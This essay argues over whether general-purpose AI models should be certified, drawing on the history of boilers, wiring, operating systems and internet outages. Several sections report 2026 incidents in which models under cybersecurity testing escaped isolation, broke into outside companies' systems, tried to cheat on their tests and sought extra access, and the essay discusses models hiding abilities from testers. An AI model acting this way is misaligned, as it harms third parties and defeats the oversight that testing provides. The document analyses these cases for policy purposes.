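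Electricians meanwhile had too many standards to follow. PASS National counts more than five nationally recognised ones in use at once. In 1897 engineers, insurers and other interested groups merged them into the National Electrical Code, which most American states and cities have since adopted as law. The code relies heavily on *listing*, in which a laboratory tests samples of a product against a published standard, lists the product if it passes, and keeps inspecting the factory. American workplace law requires listing or an equivalent for most electrical equipment. No general federal law requires it for a household toaster, but many retailers won't stock one without it. By 1998 manufacturers were putting more than 14 billion UL marks a year on new products.

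Nobody had to show that electrification would be safe. The first companies built power stations and sold current, and people died from contact with overhead wires. But independent testing before sale became normal for almost everything that plugs into the supply, so electricity is a poor example of a technology that escaped certification. The tested products include lamps, cables and kettles, which are general-purpose and far less dangerous than an aircraft. Testing was practical because each product has a few known ways to hurt someone, mainly shock and fire, and a laboratory can check whether a lamp overheats without knowing what its owner will use the light for.

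Nuclear power, the most dangerous way to generate electricity, was regulated more strictly from the start. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American company needed a government licence to build and run a reactor. No commercial reactor was operating in the country at that time, so the requirement came before any accident at one.

### Operating systems

An operating system manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Microsoft, Apple and most distributors of Linux sell or give away desktop and server operating systems without any safety certificate. Apple's licence for macOS states that the software is "not intended or suitable for use" where a failure could cause death, injury or severe damage. Its examples include "the operation of nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation or communication systems, air traffic control". A customer could still install macOS in a control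 tower, but Apple has warned that it offers no evidence that the software is safe for that use, and it leaves the responsibility with the customer.

This division of labour is *point-of-use certification*. The general-purpose component can be distributed without certification, but whoever builds it into something hazardous must get the whole application approved, including the component. This has created a separate market for operating systems that come with the evidence needed for approval. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing body, has certified QNX OS for Safety, which car makers use, to the highest integrity level in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, and to SIL 3, the second-highest level in the industrial standard IEC 61508. Green Hills Software sells INTEGRITY-178 with evidence for Level A, the top level for airborne software.

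Even these products do not become safe for every purpose. The FAA approves aircraft and the equipment installed in them, so a supplier's evidence about an operating system only becomes part of someone else's application for approval. The car industry calls such a product a "safety element out of context". Its developer has to write down assumptions about how a car maker will use it, and the car maker then has to check that they hold for the actual car.

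Size is one reason why ordinary operating systems have no such certificate. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) put good practice at just under one defect per thousand lines of delivered code, and the best results Ladkin knew of at one per 25,000. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in 2025. If a computer runs only a tenth of it, those 4 million lines would hold 160 defects at the best rate and almost 4,000 at the good-practice rate. Most would be harmless in most settings, but nobody could say in advance which ones.

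Ordinary operating systems can receive security certificates. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory evaluates a product against a written list of security requirements, and a government body issues the certificate. The demand comes largely from government buyers. From 2002, American agencies had to choose evaluated products for national-security systems. Windows 2000 received its certificate that October. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread across the world through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP. The certificate was still accurate in a sense, because its requirements assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in, but a buyer who read only the words "certified secure" would not have known that.

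Europe is also ending the exemption for ordinary systems, at least for security. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to show that products with digital elements meet basic cybersecurity requirements before selling them. The Act classes operating systems as "important" products, but a manufacturer that follows the recognised standards may still assess its own system, so the process is much less strict than the approval an airliner needs.

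### "It has never failed yet"

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows how the argument that standards bodies call "proven in use" goes wrong. For example, an engineer who wants to use an ordinary operating system in a hazardous application might argue that its record should count as proof because millions of computers already run it.

In their example, a client wants to run SIL 3 software on a real-time operating system, one built to respond within fixed time limits. SIL 3 allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a function that works continuously. The client has logs of about 10⁸ hours, or some 11,000 machine-years, in which the function never failed. By the formula for failure-free testing, that puts the upper bound on the failure rate, with 99% confidence, at

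4.6 / 10⁸ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is comfortably inside the limit.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that future use will be statistically identical to past use. Ladkin and Littlewood think a single trial of an operating system can only plausibly mean everything that happens between switching the machine on and switching it off, including every input and its timing. Almost no such sequence occurs twice. The logs therefore cover a tiny, scattered sample of the possible sequences, and the client would have to show that the new application will produce sequences distributed in the same way. They write that how anyone could do that "remains a mystery".

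A good record in one setting does not guarantee reliability in a similar one, as another of their examples shows. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs, known to the maintainers but perhaps not to the customer, switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail there, despite its perfect record and even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini had already called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to measure how much "stress" an environment puts on software, so they could not use a record from one site to predict reliability at another.

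The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so the software produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem.

A safety record can also omit failures that nobody noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood require that someone has detected every past failure, including those that something else masked. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, reused code from the earlier Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks that prevented an overdose even when the software went wrong. A fault in the shared code therefore did no visible harm on the older machine. The designers of the Therac-25 left the interlocks out because they trusted the software, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients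 massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept operating history as evidence in some cases. Their method can work for a reactor protection system that responds to a short sequence of measurements and then returns to the same starting state. Each demand on it is a separate trial, and engineers can describe the range of demands. The method is much less suitable for an operating system that runs for months and retains the effects of earlier events. A client who claims a precise failure rate from the logs needs identical conditions, because the mathematics doesn't hold without them. Engineers routinely learn from imperfectly matched experience, and someone who claims only that a long record is encouraging doesn't need to meet such a strict requirement.

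### The internet

Anyone could write software for the internet's protocols and connect it without asking a regulator whether it was safe. The only check on connecting came from American rules that, from the late 1970s, required manufacturers to register modems and other equipment that plugged directly into the telephone network. Registration showed that a device would not harm the network electrically, but did not limit the data that travelled through it.

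In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. By the usual estimate, which was partly guesswork, it disabled about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. A federal appeals court later put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and estimates of the total ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Within weeks the American government funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, but it did not introduce any approval process for connected software.

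The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall, and it disabled a display of safety information for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the operators had analogue instruments as a backup. Still, uncertified software had reached a licensed plant by a route that nobody had treated as part of the plant. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required operators to have cyber defence plans.

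On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for intrusions from inside the core of Windows, where an error can bring down the whole machine. The update contained a data file that led Falcon to look for a twenty-first input when the program supplied only twenty. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled some 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance company that specialises in outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

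Microsoft's testing scheme had given a kind of certificate to the part of CrowdStrike's Falcon software that runs inside Windows, but the scheme did not cover the data files that CrowdStrike sent to it, sometimes several times a day. CrowdStrike also did not release the faulty file to a small group of customers first, which would have limited the damage with or without certification.

Like Apple, CrowdStrike warned customers in its terms against using its Falcon software in air traffic control, life support or anything else where failure could kill. Point-of-use certification worked in the cockpit, where the flight-control computers do not run Falcon and were unaffected. Flights stopped because the ordinary computers that airlines used to check in passengers and assign crews failed. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later examined 2,232 American hospitals and detected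 disrupted services at about a third of them, though they did not measure whether patients came to harm. A single office computer in a hospital or an airline does not look like a hazardous application, but it was dangerous for so many to fail on the same morning.

### How far the premise holds

Premise A2 is true of technologies as a whole, but false if it means that individual products went unchecked. No government required proof that steam power, electricity or the internet would be safe before people could use it, and it is hard to imagine what that proof would have looked like. But federal inspectors were testing steamboat boilers by 1853, and modern kettles have usually been tested in a laboratory.

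Operating systems roughly fit a pattern in which the component needs no certification but its hazardous uses do. Boilers and electrical goods fit it less well, because the rules cover the component itself, wherever it is used, and the checks are cheap enough to apply to nearly all of them. The CrowdStrike outage does not fit it, because the damage occurred in ordinary uses and there was no obvious hazardous use to certify.

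Safety rules for steamboats, factory boilers and household wiring came only after people had died, with delays of about fifteen years to more than a century. Regulators acted earlier where they could already foresee the kind of accident that might happen. Commercial reactors needed a licence from the beginning, and aircraft software came under an existing approval system.

The history also complicates premise A3, that society still benefited from these technologies. It did, but partly because of the inspectors, insurers and codes that Argument A tends to leave out. They deserve a good deal of the credit in the case of American steamboats after 1852, and an unknown share in the case of British factory boilers. The people who wrote the rules could learn from the accidents because each explosion, however terrible, was local and left everyone else free to investigate.

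## The case against certifying general-purpose AI as a whole

Argument A depends on precedent and fairness, and the history of steam, electricity and operating systems gives it mixed support. A stronger case leaves fairness out. It holds that certifying a general-purpose model would not work and that other measures would protect people better, which could be true whatever society did about earlier technologies. It has four premises:

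- C1. Safety is a property of a use, so nobody can certify a model that has no fixed use.
- C2. Harm arises in applications, where existing law can act.
- C3. Restricting models is costly, and a restriction fails once someone outside its reach builds a similar model.
- C4. Resilience, the capacity of society to withstand, limit and recover from harm, protects better.
- Conclusion: governments should regulate the uses of AI and strengthen society's defences, and should not require approval of general-purpose models themselves.

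Narayanan and Kapoor make most of this case in two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The best comparison in C1 comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

### The motor and the blender

In 2024, Ng argued against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety assessments of large AI models and made their developers liable for some harms. The governor later vetoed it. Ng wrote in TIME that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, because a motor manufacturer cannot control what its customers build. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers, he added that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He also argued that if the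 law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

Ng accepts safety rules for individual applications of AI. In a statement to the U.S. Senate, Ng said that medical devices and self-driving cars should be safe, and that legislators could decide what they wanted from each application and regulate it accordingly.

Ng's main target was liability, which settles who pays after something has gone wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, answered that people take liability for granted with cars, aeroplanes and medicine. But those products have a main use, so the comparison assumes what Ng disputes, that general-purpose AI has one too. Ng's motor example is at least as much of a problem for certification as for liability, because a court can look at the harm that happened,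 whereas a certifier has to judge the product beforehand, without knowing how customers will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more testing would not remove the difficulty, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A criminal planning to defraud a company's employee might ask a model to summarise some public profiles and then write a persuasive email. A marketing department makes the same requests. A developer cannot block these requests to stop criminals without also losing honest customers.

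They also describe a hospital tool that Epic sold for detecting sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. If a tool with a single purpose can pass its developer's tests and then fail in hospitals, tests of a model with no fixed purpose will reveal even less about how it performs there. The example also poses a problem for C2, because the tool was already an application in a heavily regulated industry, and hospitals used it anyway.

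A motor contributes little to what makes a bomb dangerous, which weakens the comparison with an AI model. A model that can break into well-defended computers brings that ability to every product built on it, even a homework helper, and only safeguards keep users from using it. Ng himself points out that safeguards fail. Nobody knows how to stop people from removing the safety training of a model they have downloaded, and users have found ways around the protections on models that can't be downloaded. Ng uses this to argue that developers cannot promise safety, but it is also a reason to care which abilities a model has. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws the same conclusion about models that anyone can download, warning that releasing one with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

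Testers can look for such abilities without knowing who the customer will be. Buhl and colleagues take this approach in their sketch of a safety case, where they argue that the model has none of the dangerous abilities on a list. Defenders of C1 can reply that an ability is not in itself a risk. The skill that lets a burglar find a flaw in a bank's software also lets the bank find and fix it. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws automatically. For years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, yet they became standard tools of defence. A high score on a hacking test therefore does not show whether releasing the model would make the world less secure.

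This is a good argument against setting a pass mark, but someone planning a hospital's defences would still want to know the score. C1 holds in a narrower form. Nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use, but testers can establish facts about it that matter in every use.

### Harm before there was a customer

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come far more from deployment than from development. Many deployments already have a regulator. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices that contain AI. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to pause trading. When the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence, it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to weed out badly behaved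 systems, because a system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws after being told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down immediately and redesign it.

In July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that it never intended to release. The model was running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure its capabilities. No human directed the intrusion. The agents, copies of a model that carry out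 long tasks by themselves, were mostly looking for ways to cheat on their tests, and they obtained some private data from Hugging Face.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. In the case with the most serious impact that Anthropic knew of in July, the models got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

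These incidents involved no customer and no application in Ng's sense, so a regulator of hospitals or banks had no reason to act. Laws against computer intrusion still applied, but they take effect only after someone notices a break-in, and they usually require a person who intended it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

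OpenAI was also slower to stop the behaviour than the paperclip example would suggest. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reported that it had emerged more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI did eventually lock the model away and delay other training.

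A defender of C2 could say that testing is a use. The developer is the operator, the hazard is obvious, and rules could govern a test facility as they govern a laboratory that handles viruses. The defender would keep the link between safety and use but give up the claim that existing law is enough, because someone would first have to write the rules. So far, developers have written their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tighter isolation, clearer limits on what a model may access, and monitors that can stop a test in progress. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to adopt similar practices.

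Another reply is that the public never had access to these models in this state. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that its product safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked it. Both companies are judging their own products, but if they are right, the models were more dangerous before release than after it, and a requirement for approval at release would have come too late. It would never have applied to OpenAI's research model. Certification would also call for more of the kind of testing that went wrong.

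The incidents therefore count against C2 but do little to support certification at release. They support control over how developers train and test their models, and they show how much a pre-release test can miss. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had changed its mind, having found that the models would take harmful actions to complete a task and tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Its audits before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

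After the most worrying incident, Anthropic built a simulation based on it. In that simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to the real world, partly because the newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A certifier reviewing Mythos 5 before its release would probably not have asked for this test, since Anthropic had never run one like it.

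### What restriction would cost

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the 2025 essay as one of the best pieces of writing on AI, then asks what would follow if it is wrong. He accepts its view that AI will change the labour market slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he disagrees with it about risk, because AI develops abilities that even its makers did not foresee. They quote him as saying that he could understand a plan to treat AI as an "abnormal" technology, one so dangerous that the government has to stop companies from selling some products.

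They call such measures extraordinary, and give three marks by which to recognise them:

- The measure restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has happened or anyone has demonstrated it.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

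A measure can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more of them it has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

One measure from June 2026 seems to have all three. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and had taken it offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting foreign access, apparently out of concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. The government acted on expected misuse, the burden fell on the developer, and the restriction came in a private letter rather than through open legislation.

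Certification under an Act of Congress would do better on Narayanan and Kapoor's test because, although still precautionary, it would not bypass the legislature. Whether it would burden someone other than the wrongdoer depends on the harm. It would if a criminal misused a developer's model, but not if the developer's own agents broke into another company. Their test therefore makes rules for dangerous experiments easier to justify than rules for release. The Fable 5 letter also suggests that a country without a regular approval process may end up with an ad hoc one.

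Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the burden of enforcing restrictions. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public. To keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then perhaps paid access to other models. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

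Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is encryption. The American government put export controls on encryption software, proposed that every product include a way for officials to read messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode is a good warning that officials can misjudge a general-purpose tool. It is less useful as a guide to certification, because the government wanted to keep the ability to read messages, and no proof that the software was safe would have satisfied it. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention an opposite case, in which Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

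The brittleness in C3 comes mostly from open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the gap between the best models and the publicly available ones is "at most a few months". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months across a broad range of abilities. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to the latest estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October 2026. The leading open-weight model in that estimate is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

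If an American certifier took nine months to examine a model, attackers could download a similar one from abroad while law-abiding American companies waited for permission to use the original to defend themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, likewise argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading.

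But even a six-month lag has some value. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, regarding voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders more time. The lag also may not be fixed. Epoch has asked whether open-weight developers keep up partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If they do, delaying the better model would also delay the models trained on its outputs. The lag limits how long any restriction can work, so a government that imposes one needs a plan for using that time.

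### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would spend those months on resilience, which has the advantage of helping wherever an attack comes from. A hospital with well-maintained computers is better protected against criminals, whether they use an American or a Chinese model, and against a developer's agents that have escaped from a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the internet. When worms began to spread across it, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor now want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, most of which cannot afford it. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who has learned what to do from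 a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material, keep track of dangerous substances, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used one to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, the critic Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too little time for a hospital to adapt.

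Recent evidence supports him. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have always been able to find a flaw by studying its published fix, but they used to need more time and skill to exploit it. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. That helps people whose browsers update overnight, but it does less for an institution that has to check that each update works with its old equipment.

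Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the earlier transition caused harm. For a while, they write, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. Learning from attacks in this way also works only if society can withstand the first few, and people who fear a global catastrophe doubt that it can.

The bigger problem is that much of the resilience doesn't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on it underwhelming, and in 2025 they endorsed the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on dangers such as pandemics. They say this is because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into the extraordinary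 measures they would like to avoid.

This admission weakens C4, which compares defences that someone ought to build with restrictions that a government could impose next month. But a state that cannot organise security testing for its hospitals may not be able to run a competent certifying body either. Even the FAA, with decades of experience, left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. C4 is a strong argument for spending money on resilience under any policy, but it would be an argument against restricting models only if that money had already been spent.

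### Critics who deny that AI is normal

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it will change society over decades, as people gradually adopt it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity as one. Several critics reject their view of AI.

Thompson describes the view that AI systems may soon design better AI systems, which would design better ones in turn, so that dangerous abilities would appear faster than laws can adapt. He contrasts this with cars, which also changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

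*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the comparison between AI and electricity. It argues that earlier technologies assisted human thought while AI imitates it, so their history may be a poor guide. The essay grants that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. It also objects that an argument from continuity with the past, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

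In the same essay, the critic disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the danger of AI systems acting catastrophically against their makers' intentions is "speculative", meaning that it may turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not help much because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet. The critic thinks the danger from AI is more like nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI. The critic also considers biological weapons the most concrete danger, and those need only a human attacker and a helpful model.

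Both sides are partly right about the asteroid. Research can reduce some of the uncertainty, and the incidents of 2026 should change people's estimates. Models took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, over many hours and against real companies, but the incidents did not show a model pursuing a goal of its own on a large scale. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, although OpenAI found that some of its agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun seeking access that might be useful to the group.

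Whether or not AI is a normal technology, a model without a fixed use is hard to certify, and open-weight models will follow the best closed ones at the same distance. But if critics of the normal-technology view are right, a six-month delay could be worth much greater sacrifices, and some kinds of resilience could backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups and think that three would help in any future. They acknowledge that the fourth, which includes encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes in turn that their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation might hold even if their picture of AI is wrong.

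### Approval and evidence

The case is strongest against a rule that keeps every general-purpose model off the market until an official body has declared it safe. Most of its premises do not apply to a rule that requires developers to produce evidence about their models and let outsiders check it. For example, testers can measure a model's ability to break into computers without a list of its future uses, and the existence of a Chinese open-weight model does not justify an American company keeping its own test results secret.

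Narayanan and Kapoor want more evidence, and in 2025 they called on governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They support transparency requirements, reports of harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. In 2026 they listed auditing among the measures that both camps accept, and noted that the federal government had yet to take concrete action on any of them.

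Ng's objection is harder to meet because it applies to demands for evidence as well as to prior approval. He complained in TIME that developers found SB 1047's requirements ambiguous, and that the cost of compliance would fall especially hard on free, open-source projects. His objection is strongest against vague demands on small developers. It is much weaker against demands on a company that can search hundreds of millions of its own records, as Anthropic did in its later investigation.

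Public knowledge of the 2026 incidents depended on companies acting voluntarily. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day, and Anthropic began searching its records two days later. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught its incidents. A legal duty to search such records and report the findings would not require anyone to decide what the models are for. If that duty had existed in January, it would have covered the first of Anthropic's four incidents, which the company found seven months later.

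## The case from catastrophic and irreversible harm

Boilermakers and aircraft designers learned much of their craft from explosions and crashes. Supporters of Argument B fear that the worst failure of an AI system would leave nobody to learn from it. Their reasoning runs as follows:

- D1. A failure of frontier AI could be a global catastrophe.
- D2. Nobody could undo it.
- D3. So society could not learn from the first such accident, as it did with boilers and aircraft.
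- Conclusion: developers must prove that the risk is tolerable before they build or release the system.

D2 is true by definition if the catastrophe is human extinction, but less clearly true of anything smaller. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be irreversible for the dead, but the survivors could investigate it and change the rules. Societies have recovered many times from disasters that killed tens of thousands of people, which is the threshold Buhl and colleagues use. The argument applies fully only to outcomes that end humanity or permanently remove its ability to correct mistakes.

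D3 does not account for near misses, from which investigators also learn. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were near misses that warned both companies. If dangerous AI systems always failed in small ways first, society could learn from those failures and avoid the large one. D3 therefore depends on a prediction that small failures will not come first, or that people will miss them.

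### Bounded and unbounded failure

Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), they argue that engineers can usually estimate the worst case before they build. A bridge may collapse and kill people, but it will not kill a billion of them. People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many died as a result, but society could survive learning that slowly because car crashes do not end civilisation. According to Collman and colleagues, developers of frontier AI do not know the limits of the harm they could cause, and the upper bound is the extinction of all life on Earth.

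They also argue that mature industries assume they have missed something. Oil companies, for example, distinguish risks they have formally documented from those they have not, and use accident investigations to document more of them. An AI developer would need to estimate the chance that it will fail to foresee, detect, or guard against a dangerous ability. The *residual risk* is what remains after every available safeguard.

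Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would quantify that risk. Anthropic, for instance, made no commitments about highly persuasive models, saying it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic could have justified this omission by showing that the risk was below a stated percentage, but not by citing its lack of understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten their frameworks, so the findings on those two companies describe earlier versions.

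On D3, they warn that tests can show only that a model has at least a certain ability. A capable model might deliberately do badly, and testers may have only a short time to detect a dangerous ability before the model learns to hide it. Warnings could then become rarer as the danger grew. This is hard to check, because a model that hides an ability looks just like one that lacks it. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for D3, but for the more ordinary reason that Anthropic took months to check its logs.

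Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of total risk, even if the numbers are guesses, and to explain how they arrived at them. The first atomic bomb project shows why the explanation matters more than the number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, but that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The report that ruled out a runaway reaction in the atmosphere relied on physics and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too high.

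### The value of waiting

Economists have explained more precisely why irreversibility matters. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. A society that preserves the area can still develop it later, but it cannot undo development. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can act on what they learn. This is true even for people who are not averse to risk.

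A made-up example shows the effect. A new technology would bring a benefit of 1 this year. Next year, everyone will learn whether it is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is, with a further benefit of 10, and a 10% chance that it is harmful, with a loss of 50. The expected values are:

- Release now, with no way back: 1 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 5.
- Wait a year and release only if it is safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9.
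- Release now, but withdraw it in time if the news is bad: 1 + (0.9 × 10) = 10.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve immediate release even if it could not be reversed, because its net value is 5, which is above zero. But in that case waiting is worth almost twice as much. If society can withdraw the technology in time, immediate release is the best choice, even though the possible loss is just as large.

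The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to treat open-weight models differently from models that a company runs on its own servers. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, which limits the harm if someone notices the problem in time and the harm has not already spread, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The example also assumes that waiting answers the question. If people knew no more next year than they do now, they would face the same gamble, worth 4, and would have lost a year's benefit. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn more, by means that cannot cause the catastrophe. Collman and colleagues doubt that studying today's systems will reveal much about far more capable ones. If they are right, pausing would have little of the value that Arrow and Fisher describe, and the case for a pause would have to rest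 on the size of the risk.

### From fifty deaths to eight billion

Britain is one of the few countries whose government has published a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. Under *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says it still relies on the framework that includes this limit.

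At the limit, the expected number of deaths is

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 per year.

Suppose that society allowed the same number of expected deaths from an event that would kill all eight billion people alive. The highest tolerable probability would be

0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year,

or about 1.3 in a trillion. At that rate, the average wait for an extinction would be 800 billion years, almost sixty times the age of the universe.

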